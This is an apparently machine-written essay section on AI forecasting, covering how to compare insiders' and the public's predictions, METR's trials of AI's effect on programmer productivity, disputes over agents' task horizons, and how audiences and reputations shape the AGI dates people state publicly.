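### What a fair test would need

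No existing study compares all the groups on questions whose answers are now known. XPT included superforecasters and experts but hardly any lab staff, and the AI Digest survey included enthusiasts but not the general public. Anthropic has asked its staff and the public the same questions, but these are mostly about 2030. Lab leaders choose what to predict and how to word it. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organizations whose future they predict, which would rule out a comparison conducted by a lab.

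In a better test, every group, including lab staff, would give probabilities for the same questions on the same day, and neutral judges would decide the outcomes by rules written in advance. People who expect fast progress and people who expect slow progress should each choose half the questions, because the first group alone would choose too many benchmarks and the second too many statistics that take a decade to move. The judges should count each question only at its deadline, even if a surprise has already settled it.

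A superforecaster with an excellent record on elections could still be consistently wrong about AI, so good calibration on other subjects can't replace such a test. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. Overall, events happened about as often as the forecasts implied, but in some highly consequential areas the forecasts were systematically too high or too low.

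The choice of questions also determines how long the test would take. Suppose insiders give each of several independent events a 60% chance, the public gives each 40%, and the insiders' probabilities are exactly right. On average, it would take about 37 questions for the results to favor the insiders by 20 to 1. If the probabilities were 80% and 20% instead, it would take about four. The organizers should therefore look for the sharpest disagreements about the next year or two, in areas as unrelated as possible, such as robotics, drug trials, hiring and software.

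XPT will provide a small test of this kind in 2030. It asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by then that AGI exists, and superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the result will favor the experts by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it will favor the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1, which is almost no evidence about which group to trust. Anthropic could get a faster answer by asking the staff it already surveys for probabilities about 2027 and having someone outside the company score them.

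## What everyday use shows about AI's abilities

Forecasts for 2027 or 2030 take years to check, so people on both sides often argue from what they can already see AI do. In *We're living in an AI twilight zone*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) contrast a typical manager with a data scientist at Anthropic. The manager uses AI mostly as a search engine and to write better emails, and doesn't understand the hype. The data scientist watches fast-improving models all day and spends evenings and weekends discussing them with people who do the same. VandeHei and Allen write that for many people AI is "simultaneously underwhelming in daily use and terrifying in its trajectory".

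These two characters illustrate the gap but don't show who is right. The manager may never have tried the tasks that AI does best, and the data scientist may overestimate how much time AI saves. Researchers have tested the second possibility much more thoroughly than the first.

### A trial with experienced programmers

In early 2025, METR ran a randomized trial with 16 programmers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, that took about two hours each on average. They predicted how long each task would take with and without AI, and the researchers then used a simulated coin flip to decide whether AI was allowed on it. When AI was allowed, programmers could use any tool or none. Most used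 the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Earlier studies often counted lines of code or changes submitted, which can rise without anyone getting more done. METR avoided this by having programmers define each task before the coin flip and then measuring how long the task took.

| | Minutes with AI, for a task that takes 100 minutes without it |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
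| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 |
| Programmers' forecast before the tasks | 76 |
| Programmers' estimate after the study | 80 |
| Measured result | 119 |

AI slowed the programmers down, but they finished the study believing it had sped them up. The size of the slowdown is uncertain because the study had so few people, and METR's confidence interval runs from 2% to 39%. Even if the slowdown was only 2%, the programmers overestimated AI's help by 22 percentage points.

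The programmers had no easy way to notice the mistake, because a programmer does each task only once, with or without AI, and has to imagine how long the other way would have taken.

The outside experts were even further off, although they had detailed information about the study. Some of the machine-learning experts worked at leading AI labs, but their forecasts were almost the same as the economists', so knowing more about AI gave them no advantage in predicting how much it would help.

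The slowdown is weak evidence about AI in late 2026. The models were much weaker than today's, and the programmers knew their projects unusually well, having worked on them for five years on average. Becker and colleagues looked at 21 possible causes and found evidence that five contributed, many of them specific to this kind of work. They warn against concluding that AI was useless elsewhere or that later models wouldn't help in the same setting.

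### The follow-up

METR began a larger experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 programmers, including 10 from the first trial. METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the returning programmers (confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and by 4% for the new ones (from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase). Both intervals include zero change.

The true savings were probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did held back some tasks because the coin flip might have forced them to do the work without AI. One admitted avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

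Leaving out a few such tasks can greatly reduce the measured time saving. Suppose a programmer has nine tasks that take 2 hours each by hand and 1.8 hours with AI, and one that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. AI would cut the total from 38 hours to about 18, a saving of 52%. If the programmer submits only the nine short tasks, researchers will measure a saving of 10%.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave people less reason to accept working without AI. Some programmers worked on something else while an AI agent ran, so they had trouble saying how long a task had taken. METR thinks AI probably helped programmers more in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data only very weak evidence of how much.

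The first trial shows that people can badly misjudge how much time AI saves them. Since it doesn't measure how wrong they are now, nobody can correct today's reports by subtracting the roughly 40 points by which programmers overestimated their savings in 2025.

### Speed and value

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including programmers, researchers and company founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. But when METR asked how much more *valuable* their work had become, the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how it worded the question.

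People can honestly report that AI makes them much faster even when it doesn't make their work more valuable. Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week and AI doesn't speed up her main work. She spends 30 hours on that work and 10 using AI to build charts that would have taken her 90 hours by hand. Without AI, the week's output would have taken 120 hours, so by that measure she is working three times as fast. But she would never have spent 90 hours on those charts. If they are worth less than the 10 hours of main work she gave up, her week has become less valuable.

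Even the answers about value may be too high. METR looked more closely at seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see public results of the work for two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff reported the lowest gains of any group. They knew about the 2025 trial, which may have made them more accurate or led them to overcorrect. Only about 2% of people answered METR's emailed invitations, and AI enthusiasts may have been more likely to do so.

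The growth rate implied by Anthropic staff's answers depends heavily on how much time they think AI saves. If they were thinking of speed rather than value, that rate is too high, even if they are right about what AI can do.

National output provides a rough check on how much AI has raised productivity. It can rule out enormous gains across the economy, but not moderate ones, or very large ones in a few occupations. AI was assisting with about 5.7% of US work hours at the end of 2025. If people had produced three times as much in those hours, total output would have been about 11% higher, equal to five years of growth at the 2025 rate of 2.2%. No such jump occurred. If AI had made those hours 25% more productive, output would have been only 1.4% higher. Spread over the three years since ChatGPT came out, that is less than half a percentage point a year, which is hard to distinguish from normal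 variation in productivity growth.

Some evidence from inside the labs comes from changes in researchers' behavior rather than estimates of time saved. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that several teams used to hold office hours to help researchers fix broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026 as researchers turned to AI agents, and one team stopped holding sessions. This suggests that the agents were useful, since people rarely stop asking colleagues for help because of hype.

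OpenAI also asked 101 people what they would give up to keep their agents. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the median respondent would trade 40% of the team's headcount for three months of access. That trade breaks even if the remaining 60% get as much done with agents as the whole team would without them, which would make each person about 1.7 times as productive. This is within the range of METR's answers about value and well below the threefold gain in speed. But the question was hypothetical, and the respondents work for a company that sells the agents.

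### Task lengths inside OpenAI and Google

Insiders may also overrate AI because they trust benchmarks too much. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks greatly exaggerate the length of the tasks AI can do in real research. He estimates that benchmarks overstate the length of tasks AI can complete at an 80% success rate by a factor of 33 at OpenAI and 41 at Google.

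Naam calculates the benchmark figure by converting a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, into a METR time horizon. The internal figure comes from company data on how often AI succeeds at the work staff give it. The best model of early September 2026 has a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours, which Naam says is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. The smaller ratios of 33 and 41 are fairer because they compare benchmark and internal results for the same models. They imply benchmark horizons of six to seven hours.

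Twelve minutes roughly fits OpenAI's own figures, though it seems very short for agents that can work for hours. OpenAI uses an AI judge to decide whether an agent succeeded and to estimate how long a person would have needed. It leaves out cases with an unclear outcome. The Rundown AI gives the share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention. The last two rows of the table are calculated from those figures.

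| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2¼ hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The calculation assumes, as METR's does, that each halving of a task's length multiplies the odds of success by the same amount. In October, the odds were 46 to 54 for the shorter group of tasks and 35 to 65 for the longer group, so halving the length multiplied the odds by about 1.6. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. Reaching that rate from 46% takes between three and four halvings, which reduces a task of nearly three hours to about 16 minutes. That length is far outside the range of the data, so the 80% horizons are very rough.

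They also support Naam's claim that the internal 80% horizon has grown slowly. But the internal 50% horizon grew more than 2.5-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months. On benchmarks, METR's horizon has doubled every three to four months. Progress inside OpenAI therefore looks fairly close to the benchmark trend at a 50% success rate, but close to zero at 80%.

One possible reason is that AIs fail some tasks however short they are. Suppose an AI's 50% horizon is eight times its 80% horizon, so halving a task's length three times raises the odds of success from 1:1 to 4:1. Now suppose 15% of the tasks people give it are impossible, perhaps because a file is missing or the idea doesn't work. To succeed at 80% of all tasks, the AI must succeed at 94% of the possible ones, which means odds of 16:1. Reaching those odds takes another three halvings, so the measured 80% horizon falls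 to an eighth of what it was, though the AI is no less capable. The 50% horizon falls by less than half.

In an addendum to his essay, Naam discusses three objections, one of which is that some tasks are impossible. Nobody has published the share of impossible tasks at OpenAI, but a fairly small share could account for much of the 33-fold gap. A person would fail at those tasks too, so a fair comparison would require knowing how often OpenAI's researchers succeed at the same work.

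Another objection is that the Epoch index may not be the best measure to convert. METR's longest horizons are very uncertain even without a conversion. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few tasks that long, and had often guessed how long a person would need instead of measuring it.

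The ratio may also exaggerate the difference in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises steadily with length beyond 30 minutes. If the same is true inside OpenAI, AI would need little improvement to get from 12-minute tasks to 30-minute ones, and the remaining gap would be about 13-fold.

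The last objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam left Anthropic out because it has not released comparable data. Anthropic also redacted most of the key evidence for the acceleration reported in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying the evidence could help other AI developers. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible. By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, concludes that AI has not significantly accelerated Google's AI research from end to end, and that people remain involved even where AI automates parts of the work. This agrees with Naam's general point, though it can't confirm a ratio of 41.

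METR accepts part of the criticism. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published a day before Naam's essay, says those capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR included more open-ended work this time. It asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

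Many forecasts about automated research depend on how long a task a researcher can hand to AI and expect to get back finished. Naam's figures are a better guide to this than to how much benchmarks exaggerate AI's underlying ability, which they measure poorly. The AI Futures Project allows for some of the difference between benchmarks and everyday use by requiring a benchmark horizon of about a year, rather than a day or a week, before it expects an Automated Coder.

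### Why better models may not help much at work

Benchmark designers write a clear goal, supply the necessary files and decide how to recognize a right answer before AI starts a task. At work, an employee may have to do all of this first, and someone has to check the result afterwards.

Suppose a task takes an employee an hour by hand. With AI, the employee spends 5 minutes writing the request, plus the time to check the answer. If the answer is wrong, the employee still has to do the whole task by hand.

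| AI's success rate | Average time if checking takes 20 minutes | Average time if checking takes 45 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55 minutes | 80 minutes |
| 80% | 37 minutes | 62 minutes |
| 95% | 28 minutes | 53 minutes |

A rise from 50% to 80% is a large improvement on any benchmark. With the better model, an employee who can check its work quickly saves 23 minutes instead of 5. But an employee who needs 45 minutes to check it is still better off doing the work by hand, and would reasonably say the new model is no use. For example, a manager who asks for a market analysis may have to redo much of it to find out whether it is right.

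Someone other than the AI's user may also have to check its work. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, cites data on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. Individual developers kept getting more done with AI, but time spent reviewing code, bugs per developer and incidents per code change all grew several times faster. A developer who reports a large gain may be right about her own work without seeing the extra hours of work it creates for her colleagues.

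Missing context makes the problem worse. In METR's first trial, the programmers had made an average of about 1,500 changes each to their project, so they knew a great deal about it that nobody had written down. Someone in that position may find it quicker to do a task than to explain it. This should matter less as AI learns to find more of the context, but a model can't look up something that was only said in conversation.

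Even at OpenAI, agents' success rates vary widely by task. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. If researchers went from giving agents equal numbers of these two tasks to making three-quarters of them monitoring, the overall rate would rise from 52% to about 66% with no improvement in the AI. As The Rundown AI points out, part of the increase since March may have come from researchers learning which tasks to give agents. Changes in the tasks could also have lowered the rate, since OpenAI says its researchers have been giving agents more demanding work over time.

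OpenAI's researchers also use AI on a scale that few employers would pay for. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October at list prices, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the figure for top researchers at $23,000. Most employees have to use whatever model their company has approved and paid for, which may be a year old, and they may not be allowed to show it customer records or internal documents. OpenAI restricts its researchers too. In August, it let them run its new Astra model only in more secure environments, after early evidence that the model might have dangerous hacking abilities.

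The manager's disappointment is therefore good evidence about the tools used in that job but poor evidence about the best models. It is even weaker evidence about next year's models, because a model can improve for a long time before using it saves time.

### Which measurements would settle it

Insiders could be overrating how much AI helps them today while the public underrates what it will soon be able to do. Testing these two possibilities requires separate measurements.

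To test whether insiders overrate how much AI helps them today, researchers could randomly assign lab staff to work with or without AI for a month or more, and pay them enough that even enthusiasts would take part. METR has considered randomizing by person rather than by task. Participants could then no longer withhold tasks they didn't want to do without AI, but more people might refuse to join, and the study would need more participants to detect the same effect. Managers who didn't know who had used AI would judge the value of the results, and the researchers would count the time colleagues spent checking and repairing the work. If staff predicted that AI would double the value of their work and the measured gain was 20%, they would be overrating its help.

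METR's survey suggests a cheaper test, in which researchers would ask people how much they would have to be paid to give up AI for a month, then pay some of them to do it. The survey's median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month, but people may answer differently if they could actually lose access. METR would also like researchers to ask employers, who receive most of the benefit.

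To test the public's expectations, the trial should cover ordinary jobs such as bookkeeping, teaching and customer service, and give participants the best available agents and some training in using them. The participants and a sample of the public would first predict the results. If they expected almost no benefit and the agents saved a fifth of the working week, the public would be underrating what AI can already do. Repeating the trial every six months with newer models would show whether those that score higher on benchmarks also help more in these jobs.

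The labs could settle much of the dispute about Naam's ratios by publishing data they already have on success rates, both for tasks that take a few minutes and for tasks that take a few hours, using the same definitions of success and human help. They should also ask skilled people to attempt a random sample of the same tasks, without telling them which ones the AI had failed. If people succeeded at nearly all of them, AI would be much less reliable at work than its benchmark scores imply. If people also failed at 15%, much of the gap would come from the tasks.

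## How the audience changes what people say

People may not say what they believe about AI. Some hide or exaggerate their forecasts, but a speaker can also give a false impression without saying anything untrue, by mentioning only part of a forecast. Some of the gap between insiders' and the public's expectations may therefore come from which statements reach the public, and in what form.

### One forecast, three statements

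Suppose that in December 2026 a forecaster gives AGI the following chances of arriving.

| Year | Chance of arriving in that year | Chance of arriving by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 4% | 4% |
| 2028 | 7% | 11% |
| 2029 | 9% | 20% |
| 2030 | 8% | 28% |
| 2031 | 7% | 35% |
| 2032 | 6% | 41% |
| 2033 | 5% | 46% |
| 2034 | 4% | 50% |
| Later or never | 50% | |

The forecaster considers 2029 the most likely single year for AGI to arrive, but gives it only a 9% chance. The median is 2034, which is later because AGI could arrive only a few years before 2029 but many decades after it.

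Suppose a forecaster's median year for the arrival of AGI is 2034. A colleague who hears this knows what a median is and can ask about the rest of the distribution. If the forecaster tells a minister that AGI will probably not arrive before 2030, which is consistent with the same forecast, the minister may decide to leave the problem to a successor. If the forecaster writes on social media that 2029 is the most likely year for AGI, many readers will take this as a prediction that AGI will arrive in 2029. They will call it wrong if 2030 begins without AGI, even though the forecaster expects that to happen.

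The forecaster could instead have expressed the same number to the minister as a one-in-five chance of AGI within about three years, which sounds like an emergency.

People who hear only one date can also make bad plans. A student who has read "2029" might abandon a five-year degree that would finish at the end of 2031, even though on this forecast there is a 65% chance that AGI will not have arrived by then.

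### How people heard *AI 2027*

The year in the title of *AI 2027* was meant as the most likely one, but many readers took it for a median or a firm prediction. While the group was writing the scenario, Kokotajlo's median for the "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, moved from 2027 to 2028. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, the group kept 2027 because he still thought it the most likely year, and because changing it would have been annoying. Other members had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. The same post suggested treating the scenario as an "80th percentile fast" one, meaning that events had roughly a one-in-five chance of moving at least that quickly.

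In January 2026, *The Guardian*, *The Washington Post* and others reported that Kokotajlo had delayed his forecast. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objects that they compared the year the group had once thought most likely with a new median or a new model's output. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to December 2030, or about two and a half years if 2028 means the middle of the year. Anyone who started from 2027 would have overstated the change by a year. Some newspapers also attributed to Kokotajlo a date on the group's website that came from Lifland's assumptions.

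The group accepted part of the blame because it had not given much prominence to its old medians or to the year it now considered most likely. It changed the website to show Kokotajlo's forecast first.

In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues titled an update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". This time they meant that an intelligence explosion in 2027 was more likely than not, barring a deliberate slowdown. That was a much stronger claim than they had meant by the original title, but someone who took that title as a firm prediction could easily think they were repeating it.

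### Why people might not say what they think

In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran used the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting what you want because of social pressure. People can misrepresent their beliefs for the same reason. If enough of them do, each may think nobody else shares their view.

Kuran's theory explains how public opinion can change suddenly. Suppose ten researchers all privately expect AGI soon. The first will say so even if nobody else does. The second and third will each speak up once two others have, the fourth once three have, and so on up to the tenth, who waits for nine. So only the first researcher speaks. Now suppose the second leaves a job at a cautious company and becomes willing to speak after one other person has. That makes two speakers, which is enough for the third, and then each of the others follows. Soon all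 ten are saying that AGI is near, though nobody has learned anything new about AI.

If AI insiders adjust what they say to suit their audience, they should become franker when they change jobs, and their public statements should change more abruptly than their anonymous survey answers.

David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein described a different motive in *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990). In their model, managers copy each other to protect their reputations. The same reasoning applies to forecasters. Suppose two forecasters must say whether AGI will arrive by 2035, and yes and no are equally likely to be right. Each has a 50% chance of being skilled, and nobody, including the forecasters, knows who is. Skilled forecasters all see the same evidence, which points to the right answer 70% of the time. Unskilled forecasters each see evidence that is no better than a coin toss. If both report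 their evidence honestly, an onlooker who later learns the answer should estimate the chance that a given forecaster is skilled as follows.

| That forecaster was | The other forecaster agreed | The other forecaster disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 64% | 47% |
| Wrong | 53% | 20% |

A forecaster who is wrong along with everyone else ends up with a better reputation than one who is right alone. Skilled forecasters see the same evidence, so when two forecasters disagree, at least one of them is unskilled.

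Suppose one forecaster speaks second, and his evidence contradicts what the first one said. If he dissents, the onlooker's estimate of his skill will fall to 33% on average. If he copies the first forecaster, and the onlooker knows he would have done so whatever his evidence showed, the estimate stays at 50%. He therefore copies to avoid standing out, even if his own evidence is just as good. This differs from an information cascade, in which people copy because they think earlier speakers know something.

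If forecasters herd to protect their reputations, they should stay close to the dates their peers consider respectable, which might be 2050 in a university department and 2028 at a party in Berkeley. Herding can therefore favor early or late dates. Forecasters should also move together once a respected person has moved. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes several such changes after METR's report on Anthropic. Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and Paul Christiano sees a risk of AI takeover within a year. Shared evidence could explain these changes just as well. The order of the revisions would be more informative, because people who fear for their reputations should wait for someone else to go first.

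In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie argued that the people who produced knowledge about the missiles' accuracy knew its weaknesses. People who were committed to the missiles but had not produced that knowledge were more certain. Outsiders who distrusted the program or favored a rival technology were the most doubtful. MacKenzie called this pattern the "certainty trough" because, on a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work, the committed users are at the bottom of a trough.

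For AI, this suggests that the people who train and test models will hedge more than the investors, founders and enthusiasts who rely on their results. For example, people who quote METR's graph would probably make more confident forecasts than the people who produce it.

A little evidence supports this. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains from AI of any group in METR's survey. At The Curve, Pariser found that many of the people most intense about AI safety seemed to think the future was largely determined, while some lab staff thought the world was too chaotic to predict. The agreement among Anthropic's staff about a Nobel-level discovery doesn't necessarily contradict MacKenzie, because 91% of a group can expect something without any of them being very sure of it.

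### Who benefits from early and late dates

A company that says powerful AI is close may find it easier to raise money and hire people. Anthropic publicly predicted powerful AI by early 2027. An outside researcher put the chance at around 6% in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, which appeared before METR reported the recent acceleration at Anthropic. The researcher gave the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but wished it were more precise. The difference might reflect the company's interests, but people with no stake in Anthropic also disagree by this much.

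Executives have less reason to be frank about danger. According to Pariser, Anthropic's Jack Clark said at The Curve that the company was approaching a point where its commitment to revealing risks would conflict with its survival, because some disclosures could expose it to lawsuits. He suggested that the law might protect companies that blow the whistle on themselves. An executive could therefore be tempted to exaggerate how soon powerful AI will arrive and play down the harm it might do.

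Social media favors early AGI forecasts even if nobody exaggerates. Suppose 20 out of 100 forecasters expect AGI by 2028 and the other 80 expect it later. If people share each early forecast ten times as often as each later one, 71% of the forecasts that readers see will be early ones. The *AI 2027* website reportedly had almost a million visitors within a few weeks. A scenario in which AI slowly improved office software until 2045 would probably have attracted fewer.

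Academics, officials and professional forecasters have more reason to be cautious. An official who predicts AGI by 2030 will look foolish if it hasn't arrived by then. If the official says nothing and AGI does arrive, the mistake will hurt their reputation less, as in the table above, because almost everyone else in government will have missed it too.

Organizations may also avoid people whose views seem too strange. A commenter replying to Yudkowsky says Open Philanthropy considered giving his organization, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, between $0.5 million and $1.5 million, and chose the lower figure partly because of the signal it would send. The commenter also reports, as a rumor, that academics dismissed the institute as cranks.

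Confidentiality agreements may stop lab employees from discussing the unreleased results that convinced them AI will advance quickly. They can keep their forecast to themselves or state it without their best evidence, but an early date without evidence sounds like hype to an outsider.

People who plan for AGI may stress early dates because preparation is more urgent if AGI comes soon. Suppose the forecaster with the 2034 median thinks that work done today is three times as useful if AGI arrives by the end of 2029 as it would be if AGI arrived later. The forecaster gives the early outcome only a 20% chance, but it accounts for 43% of the work's expected value, so the forecaster could sensibly spend nearly half of a speech on it. Listeners who judge an outcome's probability by how long a speaker discusses it would then overestimate the chance of AGI by 2029.

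This is a good reason to give early dates more attention than their probability alone would justify, but not necessarily as much as social media gives them. Planners can also focus too much on early dates. New research fields and organizations often take five or ten years to become useful, so planners who think only about 2029 will never start them.

### What people say in private

Surveys are some of the best evidence about private beliefs, because respondents have less to gain or lose when researchers publish only group results. In large surveys of AI researchers, the typical respondent expected human-level AI to take decades. Most academics who sounded skeptical in public were therefore probably skeptical, rather than afraid to say they expected AGI soon. Fear of ridicule may still have made them reluctant to take early dates seriously, even in their own thinking.

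Surveys are less useful for judging whether executives believe their own forecasts. LEAP's experts expect AGI decades later than lab leaders do, but a difference between two groups doesn't show what the leaders privately believe. Anthropic's staff survey is more relevant, but its questions are about 2030, so the answers can't test a prediction about early 2027.

The evidence of what insiders say to each other is anecdotal. Pariser's impression of The Curve, where some sessions were off the record, was that most people thought automated AI research was perhaps a few years away, perhaps much more. Even the *AI 2027* team wasn't confident that AI would contribute 1% of GDP by 2028. These views sound less certain than the boldest public statements from the same period. But Pariser was summarizing hundreds of people, and those who made the bold statements may have been just as bold at The Curve.

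*The Sincerity Trap*, an essay from 2026, collects stories of insiders who held back. It argues that information passes through several layers, from private conversation to internal meetings to press releases, and that people at each layer leave something out without anyone needing to lie. Three of its stories bear directly on what insiders keep to themselves:

- Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to discuss AI safety without worrying about the company's business. "As long as I'm paid by Google, I can't do that," he explained.
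- Dean Ball, who had been a White House adviser on AI, said in April 2026 that he was now voicing beliefs he had kept quiet for years "for Straussian reasons". The philosopher Leo Strauss held that serious thinkers sometimes hide their real views from the public.
- The podcaster Steven Bartlett recalled a billionaire telling him that the head of a large AI company privately expected something "pretty horrific" while sounding reassuring in public.

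Hinton and Ball were describing their own behavior, so their accounts deserve some weight. Bartlett's story is third-hand and names nobody. None of the three accounts includes a private date for AGI that differs from a public one, so they are better evidence that insiders keep quiet about danger and politics than that insiders misstate their timelines.

One anecdote does concern timelines. The commenter who recalled a confidential talk in 2018 said the speakers wanted secrecy because they were afraid that people who heard AGI might be close would conclude that it was worth building but not that it was dangerous. In this case, the insiders privately expected AGI sooner than they were willing to say in public.

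Kokotajlo's forecasts, which the AI Futures Project has published in a dated history, offer a small test of whether an employer changes what someone says. In November 2023, while working at OpenAI, he publicly gave 2027 as his median for when AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs. In January 2025, after he had left, his median for AGI was still 2027. Leaving doesn't seem to have changed the date he was willing to give, but he is unusually outspoken and later gave up a great deal to criticize the company, so others may behave differently.

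Researchers could measure the effect directly by asking a large group of lab staff and academics for the same forecasts, after telling a random half that their names would appear with their answers and promising the rest anonymity. If lab staff gave earlier dates under their own names than anonymously, and academics gave later ones, both groups would be adjusting their forecasts to suit their audience, and the public would be seeing a larger gap than exists.

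### Did social pressure delay a forecast?

Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, widely known as "Bio Anchors", estimated how much computing power transformative AI would need, based on comparisons with biology such as the human brain and all of animal evolution. It then estimated that someone could afford that much computing power by about 2050. Some critics suspect that Cotra started with this date because it was close enough to justify funding research but far enough away to sound respectable. On this account, Cotra would have adjusted other inputs if the first ones had produced a date that sounded too early.

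Yudkowsky suspects that funders choose agreeable researchers and that researchers know "where their bread is buttered". He doesn't estimate how much each effect matters.

Outsiders can check part of this accusation, because the report's inputs are public. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Astral Codex Ten traces most of the error to underestimating how quickly better methods would make the use of computing power more efficient. Cotra expected a gain of about 30% a year, but the actual gain was about 200%. With smaller errors included, effective computing power grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the forecast 3.6-fold. A million-fold increase takes almost 11 years at the slower rate and less than six at the faster one. With the corrected figures, a later version of the model gives AGI in 2030.

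Cotra had relied mostly on one study of image recognition, in which the computing power needed for a given result halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 68% a year. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, partly because researchers can improve directly on a narrow test but not on a system that nobody has built. She warned that she had spent less time on this input than on any other major one, and that some readers would prefer to assume faster progress instead.

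If social pressure affected this input, it probably did so through her adjustment to the study's figure. Using that figure without adjustment would have closed a little under a third of the gap between her rate and the real one, measured in doublings. The rest of the error came from the study, which she hadn't written and which was almost the only one available.

Cotra also had to choose which biological comparisons to use, some of them very strange. But according to Astral Codex Ten, keeping only the most plausible one would barely have changed the result. Critics can still reply that in 2022 she moved her median ten years earlier mostly by changing other parts of the model, so someone in 2020 who wanted an earlier date could have found reasons for one.

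Cotra, in *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, recalled that the 2020 figures were close to her overall view at the time, although her estimates "bounced around quite a lot". If so, she wasn't privately expecting an earlier date than she published. She also noticed that very short timelines had become much more common around her since then, and she has attributed her own change mostly to further thought and conversation. Her account is consistent with people around her pulling her towards their view, but also with them pointing out real mistakes.

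The funder's incentives are also less clear than the accusation implies. Commenters replying to Yudkowsky point to a 2016 post in which Open Philanthropy's Holden Karnofsky said he gave AI high priority partly because he saw at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. One of them says most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants were aimed at scenarios with earlier dates than Cotra's median. A researcher who wanted to please such a funder had little need to make AGI look distant. Another commenter, who worked at a research center that Open Philanthropy funded, remembers the funder's staff refusing to say what they believed about something when asked, because they didn't want grantees to adopt their views.

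Yudkowsky expected replies like these. In his view, an organization can welcome dissent in conversation and still give dissenters no control over its money. An Open Philanthropy staff member who posts as lukeprog answers a related charge about how likely AI is to kill everyone. He thinks his differences with Yudkowsky have less to do with social effects on what people say.

Social pressure may have made the Bio Anchors forecast somewhat later, but nobody has shown that it did. An honest analyst who trusted the one good study available would have made most of the same error.

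### Reporting a forecast

The forecaster with the 2034 median could tell every audience the same thing: "There's a one-in-five chance of AGI by the end of 2029, and it's as likely to come after 2034 as before." Someone who has never heard of a median can understand that. In writing, the forecaster should also define AGI, date the forecast, and give the chance that AGI arrives after 2050 or never. Journalists could then compare a new median with the old one for the same milestone.

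A full distribution can still be much too narrow. According to Astral Codex Ten, Bio Anchors gave less than a 10% chance of AGI arriving as early as many forecasters had come to expect by early 2026. One critic had pointed out that the model should have used ranges instead of single values for important inputs, such as the rate at which methods improve. Uncertainty about an input should widen the range of predicted dates.

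Forecasters should also separate their own conclusions from views they adopted from others. Suppose one forecaster's own reasoning points to 2030 and another's points to 2040. After talking, each moves halfway and announces 2035. A newcomer sees two experts who agree on 2035, although neither would have chosen that year alone. If each forecaster gave both their original date and the compromise, the newcomer could see the disagreement and still use the compromise for planning. Some forecasters avoid this problem by publishing numbers close to what they would believe without deferring to anyone, but readers need to know which kind of number they are getting.

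Lifland also gives his own forecasts separately from his model's. In January 2026, his median date for an Automated Coder was about a year and a half later than the model's. For AI that matches top experts at nearly all mental work, his median was a year and a half earlier, because he thought the model left out some ways AI would speed up its own progress. Readers can use whichever forecast they trust more.

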